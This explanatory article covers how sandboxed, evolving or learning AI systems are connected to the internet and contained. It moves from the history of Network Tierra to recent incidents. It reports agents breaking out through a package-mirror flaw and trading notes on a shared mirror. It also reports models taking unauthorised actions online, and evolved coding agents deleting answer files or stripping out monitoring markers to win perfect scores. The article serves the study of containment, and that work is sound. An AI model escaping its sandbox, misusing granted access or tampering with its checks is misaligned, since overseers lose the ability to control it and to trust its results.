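# Connecting a sandboxed, evolving AI system to the internet: containment, interface and escape

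## What does it mean to connect a sandboxed, evolving AI system to the internet?

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what the programs inside it can read, change or reach. Developers train and test AI systems in sandboxes because a system that writes and runs its own code may do things nobody planned. Connecting such a system to the internet means making an opening in the sandbox. The opening usually works like a web browser, in that the system requests pages and reads what comes back. Choosing a suitable opening is hardest when the system changes inside the sandbox, through evolution or training, because an opening that suits one version may not suit a later one.

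The idea predates today's chatbots. In the 1990s, the Network Tierra project put small self-copying programs on computers linked by the internet. Most of the recent evidence concerns language models working as agents. These models take many steps in a row with tools such as a command line or a browser, and their developers train them by rewarding success. Findings about one kind of system may not hold for the other.

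### The sandbox and its parts

*Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a sandbox in the ordinary security sense as a system that runs an untrusted application with only essential permissions, usually without access to files or the network.

Suppose a company is training an agent to answer research questions, such as how rainfall in Kenya has changed since 1990. The agent has to find the figures on the web, install a statistics package (a bundle of ready-made code), run the calculation and write an answer. The company would like it not to access or change anything else.

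One way to sandbox an agent is to give it a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs inside a real one. The agent can wreck the simulated computer without harming the real one. A container is lighter. It is an isolated group of processes that has its own view of the system but shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, explain that a container's files should include only what the application needs, and that the host's kernel supplies the rest. A flaw in that kernel can therefore weaken the isolation of every container on the machine, which is why people normally consider a virtual machine more secure. However, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports the security firm Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf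 virtual machine will not contain a modern agent skilled at hacking.

With either kind of isolation, the agent still has no rainfall figures. A proxy, a program that makes network requests on behalf of the sandbox, can fetch them. It can also refuse requests, often by checking each one against an allowlist of permitted addresses. GitLab, which sells a software-development platform with a sandbox of this type, warns that every service on the allowlist widens what the agent can reach, because an agent that takes over a service can use that service's own connections.

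OpenAI had a full-scale version of this arrangement, which it describes in its technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Each run had its own container, with tools that included a command line, a browser and a package installer. The agents got packages from an internal mirror, a server inside OpenAI's network that stood in for the public collections. Some workloads had a centrally controlled cache for web pages, while others were meant to run with no internet access.

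An air gap is stricter than any proxy because it leaves no network connection between the sandbox and the outside. People have to carry data across by hand, for instance on a disk. TechTarget uses the term more loosely to include "logical" air gaps, which separate systems on the same network by means such as encryption and access rules. Behind a true air gap, the research agent could answer only from its training and whatever library someone had copied in.

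The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, classifies isolation along three axes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*: tooling (which tools the agent has, and whether it can run code), host (whether it can get out into the machine underneath) and network (which outside systems it can contact). A system that people call a sandbox can be tightly restricted on one axis and wide open on another.

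### Evolving, learning, or merely running

An evolving system is a population of programs that multiply by copying. The copies differ a little from their parents (variation), some programs leave more copies than others (selection), and their descendants keep the differences (inheritance). A designer may set a score that determines which programs reproduce, or the programs may compete for memory and processor time. The population changes as some programs replace others, so no individual program has to learn anything.

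A learning system can be a single model whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and an update makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the research agent gets the rainfall question right, the update makes the steps that led to the answer more likely, including any detours.

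A model that a company has finished training and now only uses is a different case. It can still surprise people, because it adapts within a task and tries other approaches when one fails. But each new run starts from the same weights, and nothing carries over from earlier runs unless something outside the model has kept a record.

The difference between a fixed system and an evolving one matters for anyone who tests a sandbox. Suppose a fixed model would find a particular flaw once in 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs will miss it about 99 times in 100, but over 100,000 runs the model is almost certain to find it. That scale is realistic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In a learning or evolving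 system, the rate itself can change. If exploiting the flaw helps with the task, the run that found it earns a reward, or the program that found it leaves more descendants. The system then finds the flaw more often, and the rate measured in the earlier test no longer applies.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that cybersecurity tests create "selection pressure towards persistence and creativity". The evolutionary term fits training, or tests whose results shape the next model, but not tests of a finished model, whose weights don't change. Anthropic's advice makes sense either way. It recommends verifying the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, and first having the model itself look for a way out, without internet access and under close human supervision. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found that success at breaking out of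 containers rises with model size and with the computing budget per attempt, so a sandbox's success in containing last year's model is weak evidence that it will contain this year's.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a hypothetical system with human-level or greater ability. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out that the tests that would reveal whether such a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe. Better testing does not fully remove this circularity.

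### What crosses the wall

Three flows need governing: information coming in, actions and information going out, and state that persists from one run to the next.

When an AI system downloads a rainfall table or a statistics package from the internet, it also takes in anything a stranger has written into the page or the code. A system can also gather information without browsing. In one experiment, AISI cut an agent off from the outside network, apart from internal proxies to language models, and told it to explore its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research.

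Read-only access, which is meant to let an agent fetch pages but change nothing, still lets it send information out. To get a page, the agent has to send a request, and a request can carry text, such as search terms. *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a blunt remedy in OpenAI's coding agent, whose default settings disable the network for the commands that the agent runs. This blocks uploads of data, but it also blocks downloads of the software that many tasks need.

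State is whatever one run leaves behind for another, such as files, accounts, notes on a shared server, updated weights or a surviving population. Babcock and colleagues want a container to stop a system from storing information between tests, and to let operators return the hardware to a pristine condition afterwards. Ordinary containers do only part of this. Chandramouli and colleagues explain that operators are supposed to destroy and replace a container instead of altering it, and to keep lasting data in a store outside, so the state collects there. In May 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI could not get a file that its task required, and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. It left the note on the package mirror, which all the runs shared although each had its own container. Other agents found notes of this kind and added their own, until the mirror served as a message board.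 They used the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and needed no security flaw.

Wiping disks does not remove state stored in a model's weights, so developers have to restore an earlier saved copy of the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Developers of an evolving population could similarly restore an earlier generation, but this works only if no program has already copied itself somewhere else.

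### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of stopping a program from leaking information predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service that someone else wrote, and fears that the service will leak the data to its owner. The service might remember the data until the owner calls, write them to a file, send them in a message, or encode them in the bill. It might also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program can decode the data from changes in speed. This last method uses a covert channel, a route that carries information although nobody designed it to. Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, and observed that confinement is then certain if the program calls no other program,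 but he found this rule "quite impractical". His workable version lets the program call others, provided that each is either trusted or confined as well. The customer must also determine everything about the program that outsiders can see, such as the size of the bill and the load on the machine. Where that is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

A research agent with a browser fits Lampson's confinement rules badly. Its developer deliberately gives it a memory through training, and it contacts servers all over the world that the developer neither trusts nor confines. Under Lampson's rules, a package mirror must also be either trustworthy or confined, and OpenAI's was neither. Lampson was worried only about leaks. He thought engineers already knew well enough how to stop an untrusted program from reading or changing data without permission. That confidence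 looks dated now that agents can find new security flaws.

### Why anyone wants the connection

A model's training data stop at some date, so the research agent needs newer sources to report this year's rainfall. It also needs software packages, which depend on other packages, and nobody can list in advance everything a novel question will require. Training on live pages, with their dead links and conflicting figures, should also make the agent better at handling such pages later.

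Testers may connect a sandboxed agent to the internet to see what it can do with that access. AISI built its toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran an agent's Python code securely but kept the agent from the internet or the file system, so tests in them showed little of what it could do with both. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to a test against the risk. It now runs cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, with exceptions.

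Cutting the internet connection also carries a risk if the task depends on it. On 8 May 2026, during a training run without internet access, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, a spreadsheet exercise that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent worked on it at length, then tried and failed to break through the package mirror. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before each evaluation that the challenge is solvable in principle.

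### Breakout, open door, misused access

News reports tend to call any of these incidents an escape, though the events differ in kind and so do the remedies.

In a breakout, the system gets through a barrier that was supposed to contain it. The Hugging Face intrusion was a breakout, since OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet. Even so, their sandbox was by design not completely cut off from the network, as Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji noted in *What went wrong* (Gold, CNN, July 2026). The flaw was in the software the agents used to install packages.

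In other cases, the sandbox was open from the start. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. They took what Anthropic calls an open path. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The web address of Fortune's (2026) story on the first three nonetheless contains the words "claude escaped test". TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security vendor, distinguishes flaws that models exploited from routes that configuration errors left open. Such errors can be easy to miss. In GitLab's product, if the sandbox cannot start, the job by default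 runs without it and leaves a warning in the log.

An AI system can misuse internet access it has been given without escaping its sandbox. In August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Stronger isolation helps against a breakout, and checking the configuration before the run starts helps against an open door. Neither does much about misused access, which requires limits on what the agent may do online, monitoring, and training the agent itself. One kind of incident can also lead to another. The agents at OpenAI that traded notes in May used a login they were entitled to use. By the end of that month, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the same server, relying partly on information in the notes.

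## How did Network Tierra put evolving programs on the internet in the 1990s?

In 1989, Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware, set out to make computer programs evolve. Evolution in a rainforest is too slow to watch, but Ray expected programs that copied themselves with occasional errors to evolve by selection as fast as a processor could run them.

Ray first planned to write the programs in real machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out directly, and to let them compete for the memory of an ordinary personal computer. *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992) describes the precautions he had in mind: an isolated computer with a label reading "containment facility" and metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. The computer would have been air-gapped, but a program might still have reached one of the university's shared computers through negligence or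 sabotage, and from there the international networks. A year earlier, a student at Cornell had released the Internet Worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Unlike the worm, Ray's programs would evolve, and selection would favour the variants that people found hardest to remove.

In October 1989 Ray took the idea to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer worked on artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in man-made systems. They advised him to invent an imaginary computer, simulate it inside a real one, and write his programs in a language that only the imaginary computer could run, so that they would not work outside the simulation.

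Langton and Farmer also doubted that the project would work. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalls their objection that computer languages are so "brittle" that random changes to a program would produce only junk. The imaginary computer helped with this too, because Ray could design its language to tolerate errors. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray gives the danger of ever-changing viruses as the most urgent reason for avoiding real machine code. He adds that programs in real machine code might be so brittle that they barely evolve, in which case the danger might not arise.

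### How Tierra works

Ray named his imaginary computer Tierra, Spanish for Earth. It imitates a processor that nobody has ever built, whereas an ordinary virtual machine imitates a real one so that existing software can run on it.

The programs occupy a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which held about 60,000 instructions in most of his early work. Every program has its own simulated processor, and Tierra gives each one a short turn in rotation. A program uses its turns to copy itself into another part of the soup. When the soup is full, a routine called the reaper kills programs to free space, starting roughly with the oldest. Programs that generate errors move up the reaper's queue, so it kills badly damaged ones sooner.

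Tierra introduces errors in several ways. It flips random bits in the soup, alters some instructions as programs copy them, and occasionally makes an instruction give a slightly wrong result, such as a sum that is off by one. Agnès Charrel, who helped Ray build the network version, attributes Tierra's tolerance of these errors to its small instruction set in *Tierra Network Version* (1995). An instruction on a common processor of the time took up 32 bits, so a mutation drew from more than four billion possible patterns, most of them useless in context. Tierra's original language had only 32 instructions, which fit in five bits, so every five-bit pattern was a valid instruction.

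Programs in Tierra also refer to places in memory by pattern, not by exact address. A jump instruction followed by the pattern 0001 sends the program to the nearest occurrence of the opposite pattern, 1110. If a mutation shifts the code by one place, the jump still works.

### The parasites

Ray ran his first self-copying program, 80 instructions long, on the night of 3 January 1990. He expected to spend years improving the design before anything evolved. According to Levy, programs of 79 instructions soon overtook the original, because a shorter program takes less processor time to copy. Then a program of only 45 instructions began to spread. It was a parasite that could not copy itself alone and used its neighbours' copying code. Ray thought at the time that a program needed at least about 60 instructions to copy itself, but later programs did it with as few as 20.

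Some host programs then evolved so that the parasites could not use them, and new parasites evolved that got round this immunity. Some hosts also diverted the parasites' processor time into copying the hosts, which drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs came to depend on close relatives to reproduce, and a new kind of parasite then evolved to exploit that dependence. At one point Ray switched off mutation to stop evolution, but it continued because the programs were mixing pieces of one another's code in their offspring.

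The parasites broke no rule. *Tierra Tutorial* (Ray and Hart, 1999) explains that Tierra's default setting stops a program from writing to another program's memory but not from reading or running the code there. Ray had not foreseen what programs could do with that permission.

According to Grow by Ginkgo (2021), a magazine that interviewed Ray, evolution in Tierra always levelled off after this early inventiveness. Ray thought the programs' environment was too simple. On a single computer, a program of 20 to 60 bytes would beat anything more elaborate because it took less time to copy itself.

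### A virtual network inside the real one

Ray's remedy was a larger and more varied environment. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles recounts that, at an artificial life conference in the summer of 1994, he presented the idea of releasing Tierra on the internet. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked for spare processor time on thousands of computers. He hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of diverse many-celled animals. More processor time would be free at night, so he imagined programs migrating around the planet to stay on the dark side. People could search the reserve for useful software, much as their ancestors had found wild plants and animals worth domesticating. They could then "neuter" the software before selling it.

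Network Tierra was designed to keep the evolving programs from having direct contact with the internet. Each participating computer was to run a Tierra server, software that did not mutate or copy itself and that a person had to install. In *Network Tierra FAQ*, Ray compares these servers to web servers, which let browsers see only certain files. A Tierra server gave the evolving programs access to one block of memory but not to the disk. When a program executed an instruction to migrate, the server sent the program's code, as data, to a server on another computer, where the code could again run only in the simulation.

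In his proposal, Ray compared this to email. Nobody controls the people who write the messages, and some are malicious, but the mail program treats their words as data and the network is not harmed. Similarly, wild programs would produce Tierra's messages and a well-behaved program would carry them. The comparison was optimistic even in 1995. The Internet Worm had already spread partly through a flaw in a widely used mail program, so the program carrying the messages could not be assumed to behave well.

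Ray also restricted where messages could go. An evolving program could specify any address, and after a few mutations the address might be invalid. Tierra therefore replaced every requested address with the one on its list of participating computers that differed from it in the fewest bits, a measure known as Hamming distance.

Real internet addresses had 32 bits, but a four-bit example shows the rule. Suppose that only the computers at 1001 and 0100 run Tierra, and a program requests address 1011. That address differs from 1001 only in the third bit and from 0100 in all four, so Tierra sends the message to 1001. Even if there is a computer at 1011, it receives nothing because it does not run Tierra.

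Tierra turned a forbidden request into a permitted one, whereas a modern proxy with an allowlist refuses it. A program therefore could not learn which outside addresses existed by noting which requests failed. The address rule kept evolving programs inside the Tierra network, but it did not control who joined. Whenever a server received a message from a computer that was not on its list of participants, it added that computer.

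Ray promised hard limits on each program's network traffic "to prevent mutants from spewing to the net". If total traffic was still too high, he suggested charging programs for network access, so that selection would favour those that used less of it.

### The security workshop of 1995

Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project. *Security* (Ray, 1995) summarises a workshop where he opened the discussion of security. Shimomura distinguished between what designers want a system to allow and forbid, what they think it does, and what it really does. Finding out what it really does requires testing, because it is sometimes very hard to prove that a system behaves as its designers believe.

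One of Shimomura's two concerns specific to Tierra was hijacking. A large Tierra network would be, in effect, a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world. Someone might write a program that competed well in the soup while also doing a private computation, such as code-breaking, on other people's machines. Ray compared such a program to bananas planted in a rainforest, which die. He argued that the extra work would slow the program's copying, so selection would eliminate either the whole program or the part that did the private work. Shimomura was not persuaded, and some others at the workshop thought a talented programmer might keep such a program going for long enough.

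Ray then proposed a way around his own objection. An attacker could set up fake Tierra servers and flood the network with fresh copies faster than selection removed them. Everyone agreed that this could work, though it would be difficult. The group thought that the project should probably develop tools to detect flooding, but that a single introduced program would probably be impossible to detect.

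Shimomura's other concern was privacy. Evolving programs could use a sensing function, called TPing, to measure how fast Tierra was running on another computer. Tierra ran slowly when the owner was using the machine for something else, so the measurements might reveal when people were at their desks. The workshop participants decided that the documentation should disclose both risks so users could choose whether to accept them.

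In December 1996, to avoid annoying users, Ray's team made Tierra sleep for twenty minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. The speed that the sensing function reported for that machine then fell to zero. Ray could therefore chart, from a computer in Japan, which machines in the network people were using and for how long. This was a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and the twenty-minute pause had made it easier to read.

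The most common public fear was that the programs would escape and run wild on the internet. Workshop participants unanimously dismissed this, saying that the virtual network confined the programs securely, but nobody had yet attacked the system to check. Institutions had offered about 130 computers for a trial network, mainly so that Shimomura could experiment with it, but Ray (1995) notes in *A network experiment* that Shimomura did not want to do so during the workshop. The group's confidence therefore rested on the designers' beliefs about how the system worked rather than on the tests Shimomura had called for.

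### Askenazi's bulldozers

Manor Askenazi, a participant in the second workshop, tried to hijack the network in 1996. He ruled out fake servers as inelegant and wanted to win by competition, as Shimomura had suggested. *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (Ray, 1996) describes his two-stage plan. Highly optimised programs would first crowd out the wild ones and then kill themselves. Programs slowed down by carrying useful work could then move into the empty soup without competition.

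Askenazi's attempt had not worked by June 1996, because the suicidal behaviour evolved away before the takeover was complete. When a mutation disabled a program's suicide code, the program kept copying itself quickly. This supports Ray's argument about bananas, at least for behaviour that deprives a program of descendants. It is not evidence about flooding, which Askenazi did not try.

The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants to build a safety mechanism into an evolving program, because an instruction to stop copying on command would also leave a program with fewer descendants. Ray had planned to disable both copying and mutation in any software that people took out of the reserve, but this avoids the problem only after the software has left.

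### The test runs of 1996 and 1997

Ray started the network experiment with a program that had two parts. One used the sensing function to look for the computer with the most processor time per resident program. The other copied the program and sent the offspring to that computer. Ray hoped that evolution would add more specialised parts, the way animals evolved many types of cell.

In mid-May 1996, his team ran the system on four computers for five days with mutation switched off. The sensing did not work properly, but the system kept running. On 27 May they switched mutation on, and Tierra soon crashed with segmentation violations, errors that occur when software tries to use memory in a way the operating system does not allow. Mutated programs had used the full range of instructions, including some new ones that nobody had tested. The team spent the next two weeks fixing the faults.

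Security testers get a similar effect deliberately by feeding software random input, a technique called fuzzing. These faults were in the simulator, the software that was supposed to separate the evolving programs from the real computer. Ray reported no escape, but a memory fault of this sort can sometimes let an attacker run code on the host. Ray and Hart later listed among Tierra's design features that no instruction could cause an error that crashed the virtual machine, but in May 1996 the software did not yet meet that standard.

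With the crashes fixed, the team found that more than 90 per cent of migrating programs never arrived, even on a local network, because messages were overflowing the buffers where they waited for processing. Programs that sent their offspring away usually lost them, so the population rapidly evolved to reproduce at home. Ray wanted programs to migrate, so at Askenazi's suggestion he added an "apocalypse" that periodically killed every program on a computer, leaving only lineages with members elsewhere. Ray (1998), in *Network Tierra*, calls this an absolute selection against staying put. The team did not solve the problem of lost messages until October 1996, when Joseph Hart rewrote how Tierra sent and received them.

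Meanwhile, the volume of sensing requests grew a hundredfold or even a thousandfold early in a run. The starting program requested new information about a computer only if its existing information was too old. When a mutation damaged the code that made this check, the program requested ever fresher information. The extra traffic was a side effect of the damaged code and did not benefit the programs.

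Ray first increased the processor time for a sensing request from one cycle to ten and made it fatal for a program to send one while an earlier reply was still unread. He then had Tierra collect the information automatically, so that programs no longer needed to request it. Mutants kept sending requests, and bursts of traffic continued. In 1997 he removed the request from the language, and the bursts became much smaller. The longer processing time had discouraged programs from using the request, but they could still send one by accident as long as the instruction existed.

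The first test with everything apparently working ran for about four days in November 1996. By the midpoint, common programs had stopped comparing computers and just worked down the list. A program sampled at the end had lost its sensing part completely. One reason may have been that Ray's team limited each program to 16 simulated processors, and the copying part normally used a power of two. A program that kept one processor for sensing could use only eight for copying, while a program without sensing could use all 16.

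The December test involved about 140 machines at seven institutions in Japan, the United States and Europe. Of roughly half a million speed readings collected over 48 hours, 37 per cent were zero, which meant that Tierra was asleep on that machine. Any program sent to a sleeping machine died. Although this should have favoured programs that checked a machine before moving to it, the sensing part degenerated again, and programs that picked a destination with a random number generator took over. Ray suspected that conditions on the machines changed too erratically for his strategy to predict. In January he gave the starting program eight sensing processors so that it could compare more computers, but programs that chose at random still prevailed.

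On 14 February 1997, somebody complained that Tierra was causing "packet storms", bursts of messages that clogged the network. Ray withdrew Tierra to machines at ATR, the research institute near Kyoto where he now worked. There the team traced one source of the bursts to a bug combined with the apocalypse, which Ray had added to encourage migration. The bug could stop a computer from receiving any messages. When the next apocalypse killed all of that computer's programs and scrambled its soup, no migrants could arrive to repopulate it. Tierra left one processor running the scrambled code. By then the language had 64 instructions, so about one instruction in 64 was a sensing request, and the computer could send out floods of these requests for up to a day.

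Other bursts came from sudden waves of migration. In one case, outgoing traffic rose about tenfold for three hours. Ray wondered whether mutants had appeared that only moved between computers, never staying long enough for the reaper to reach them. He wrote such a program, 16 instructions long, and released 400 copies into a four-computer network. They were gone in less than ten minutes, so he ruled out that explanation, but he did not find another.

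A full-scale test at the end of August 1997 showed that the main problem was Tierra's normal traffic, not the bursts. It overloaded the connections of some sites and made up as much as half of all traffic in and out of others, which Ray considered unacceptable. The 1995 proposal had promised hard limits, but the project still needed them two years later. Ray's team planned to route messages between sites through a server that would measure and limit them, much as a modern proxy does.

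The sensing strategy had failed partly because of faults in the software. In early November 1997, Hart found a bug that let every program see only the first 15 or so computers on the list, even when the network had 150. After he fixed this and a few other faults, the team started a new run on 60 machines at ATR, and the sensing part survived prolonged evolution for the first time. The earlier populations had adapted to Tierra with its bugs, so Ray could not tell from their behaviour alone whether his strategy was bad or his software was broken.

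### How the project ended

Network Tierra never became the permanent reserve on thousands of computers that Ray had proposed. The tests he described in 1998 involved only about 150 machines, though *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists papers from 2000 and 2003 on the project's evolving programs.

There are two explanations for the lack of growth. Grow by Ginkgo reports that the programs reproduced so quickly that the network traffic became extremely expensive. Ray gave a different reason in June 2006, in *Interview with Tom Ray* by Second Part To Hell, a self-described virus writer. He said that he had released the source code for the network version but had never fostered a very large network, because he was not convinced that one would produce a digital Cambrian explosion. The two explanations are compatible. The 1997 tests show that traffic was a serious obstacle, and Ray had less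 reason to overcome it if he doubted that a larger network would help. By 2006 he had moved on to studying how drugs affect the mind.

### Why the containment held

None of Ray's accounts describes an evolving program running outside Tierra. However, the trial was much smaller than his proposal and took place among institutions that had agreed to take part. It also harmed outsiders through the packet storms. Tierra allowed both the messages and the computers they were sent between, but nobody wanted so many messages. Confining the programs to Tierra could not prevent this misuse of the access they had been given.

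Tierra's foreign machine code offered protection because a Tierran program copied onto an ordinary computer could not run. A browser-using agent, by contrast, writes ordinary code, which it needs in order to install a statistics package or do most of the work people want from it. If that code gets out of the sandbox, it can run on other computers.

Evolving programs also had no contact with real web content. They received code and a few measurements from other Tierra servers, so a stranger who wanted to influence them had to join the network first. Ray expected this to keep them from sensing the real network at all, but their speed readings partly reflected people's working hours. A language-model agent with a browser, by contrast, reads whatever strangers have published, and what it reads can change what it does next. Ray's comparison with a mail program doesn't hold for such an agent, because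 it assumes that the receiving software treats a message purely as data, and a language model has no firm boundary between text to consider and text to act on.

The limits of evolution as an optimiser probably did at least as much as the sandbox to keep Tierra's programs from escaping. The crashes of May 1996 showed that mutated programs could trigger serious faults in the simulator. But evolution in Tierra worked by small improvements, each of which had to yield more copies. Ray found that it could make a program 5.75 times more efficient in a few hours. Breaking out would have taken a series of steps that brought no extra copies, and a program that crashed the simulator also brought down its own population. An agent, by contrast, can work towards a goal through steps that bring no benefit until the end. If a service crashes, the agent can read the error message, work out what went wrong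 and try again.

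## Why do evolving and learning systems find gaps their designers missed?

A gap in a sandbox is a difference between what its designers think it allows and what it actually allows. Designers look for gaps by reasoning about the system and testing it, but evolution and training can find them without understanding the system. They make so many varied attempts that one may hit a gap by accident (search). Success then brings copies or reward, which make similar attempts more common (amplification).

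### The arithmetic of search and amplification

Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on a gap. The chance that a million independent attempts all miss it is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one attempt finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Three million attempts raise this to 95 per cent.

If one program in a population of a million finds the gap, and exploiting it lets a program reproduce 1.5 times as fast as the others, the ratio of exploiters to everyone else grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. After n generations the ratio is about 10⁻⁶ × 1.5ⁿ, which reaches 1, an even split, when n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.5), or about 34. An observer would notice little for most of that time, because exploiters are only about 0.3 per cent of the population after 20 generations. Ten generations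 after the even split, they are 98 per cent.

The search formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A thousand identical programs trying the same thing count as roughly one attempt. Agents that share notes can raise each other's chances of success. If the design makes something impossible, more attempts don't help. In Tierra, increasing the penalty for using the sensing instruction didn't stop programs from sending sensing requests, so Ray stopped them by removing the instruction.

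The growth formula assumes that offspring inherit the exploit, that its advantage stays constant and that the first exploiter's line survives. If each exploiter leaves 1.5 copies on average, and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the first one's line dies out about 42 per cent of the time, so search may have to find the gap more than once. The advantage can also disappear, as it did for Tierra's parasites when their hosts became immune.

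In reinforcement learning, an update can strengthen only behaviour that occurred in the attempts it is based on, so a one-in-a-million behaviour gets few updates and may never take hold. But a model uses the same weights for every task, so rewarding it for getting round one broken tool may make it more likely to get round others. Impossible tasks make this worse, because only attempts that exploit a gap can earn a reward.

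### Evolved programs and circuits

Researchers who evolve programs have for decades told each other stories about programs exploiting gaps their designers missed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories from the people involved. One is about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, giving more offspring to versions that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and it produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list has nothing out of order.

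In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the right answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks when they were missing.

The deletion also gave the program's rivals perfect scores, so the program gained no advantage over them. Search alone did the damage by changing the environment that all the programs shared. An escape from a sandbox could also do harm without amplification, because it may only have to happen once.

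Lehman and colleagues explain that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than solving the problem, so search is likely to find the loophole first. They think mismatches between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for are probably the most common surprise in the field. Their collection can't be used to measure how common these mismatches are, because they asked colleagues for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions.

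Most of these stories involve a flaw in the scoring rather than in a sandbox, but search and amplification work the same way on both. Search can also exploit physical effects that nobody considered part of the experiment. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, from ten transistors. The target was 25,000 cycles a second. A random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to get evolution started.

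Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They had apparently become radios, amplifying signals from nearby PCs that stayed steady for the two milliseconds of the measurement. They used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. Another circuit worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that Layzell used to measure it, and some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

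Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences that a programmer has included. This favours confining evolving programs to a simulated world, as Tierra did. But programmers also make mistakes that evolving systems can exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated swimmers that exploited errors in the simulator's arithmetic, reaching impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.

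### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The variation in these experiments was blind, but in some newer systems a language model proposes the changes, so useful ones turn up in far fewer attempts. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents this way. The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead of requiring a proof.

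The system starts with one agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model's weights stay fixed and only the code evolves. In each round, an agent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be parents in later rounds. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

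Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. The best agent's lineage twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents. In Tierra, less successful variants usually died out, which made an escape that required many steps unlikely. An archive removes part of that protection by keeping such variants available as parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits, "limited network access" and no ability to modify the host. Sakana AI, which worked with them, mentions human supervision and "strict limits on access to the web" in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The language models ran on their providers' servers, so the system as a whole could not be air-gapped. Neither account reports an escape.

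Both accounts do report reward hacking. The agents sometimes made up results instead of running a tool, such as a log of their code passing tests they never ran. Sakana AI counts these fake logs as reward hacking. The logs may have been plain errors, since Zhang and colleagues found that the underlying model tended to invent tool results when working from a very long text.

The researchers then tried to use evolution to reduce the problem. They had the system insert special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent's score fell. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that produced the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The agent with the second-highest score, 1.67, had reduced the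 problem without cheating. The run was small, however, and tested each agent on only three tasks.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by the performance of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. If an agent like Live-SWE-Agent is tested in a sandbox before a task, it may finish the task with tools that the test did not cover.

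### What OpenAI found in its training runs

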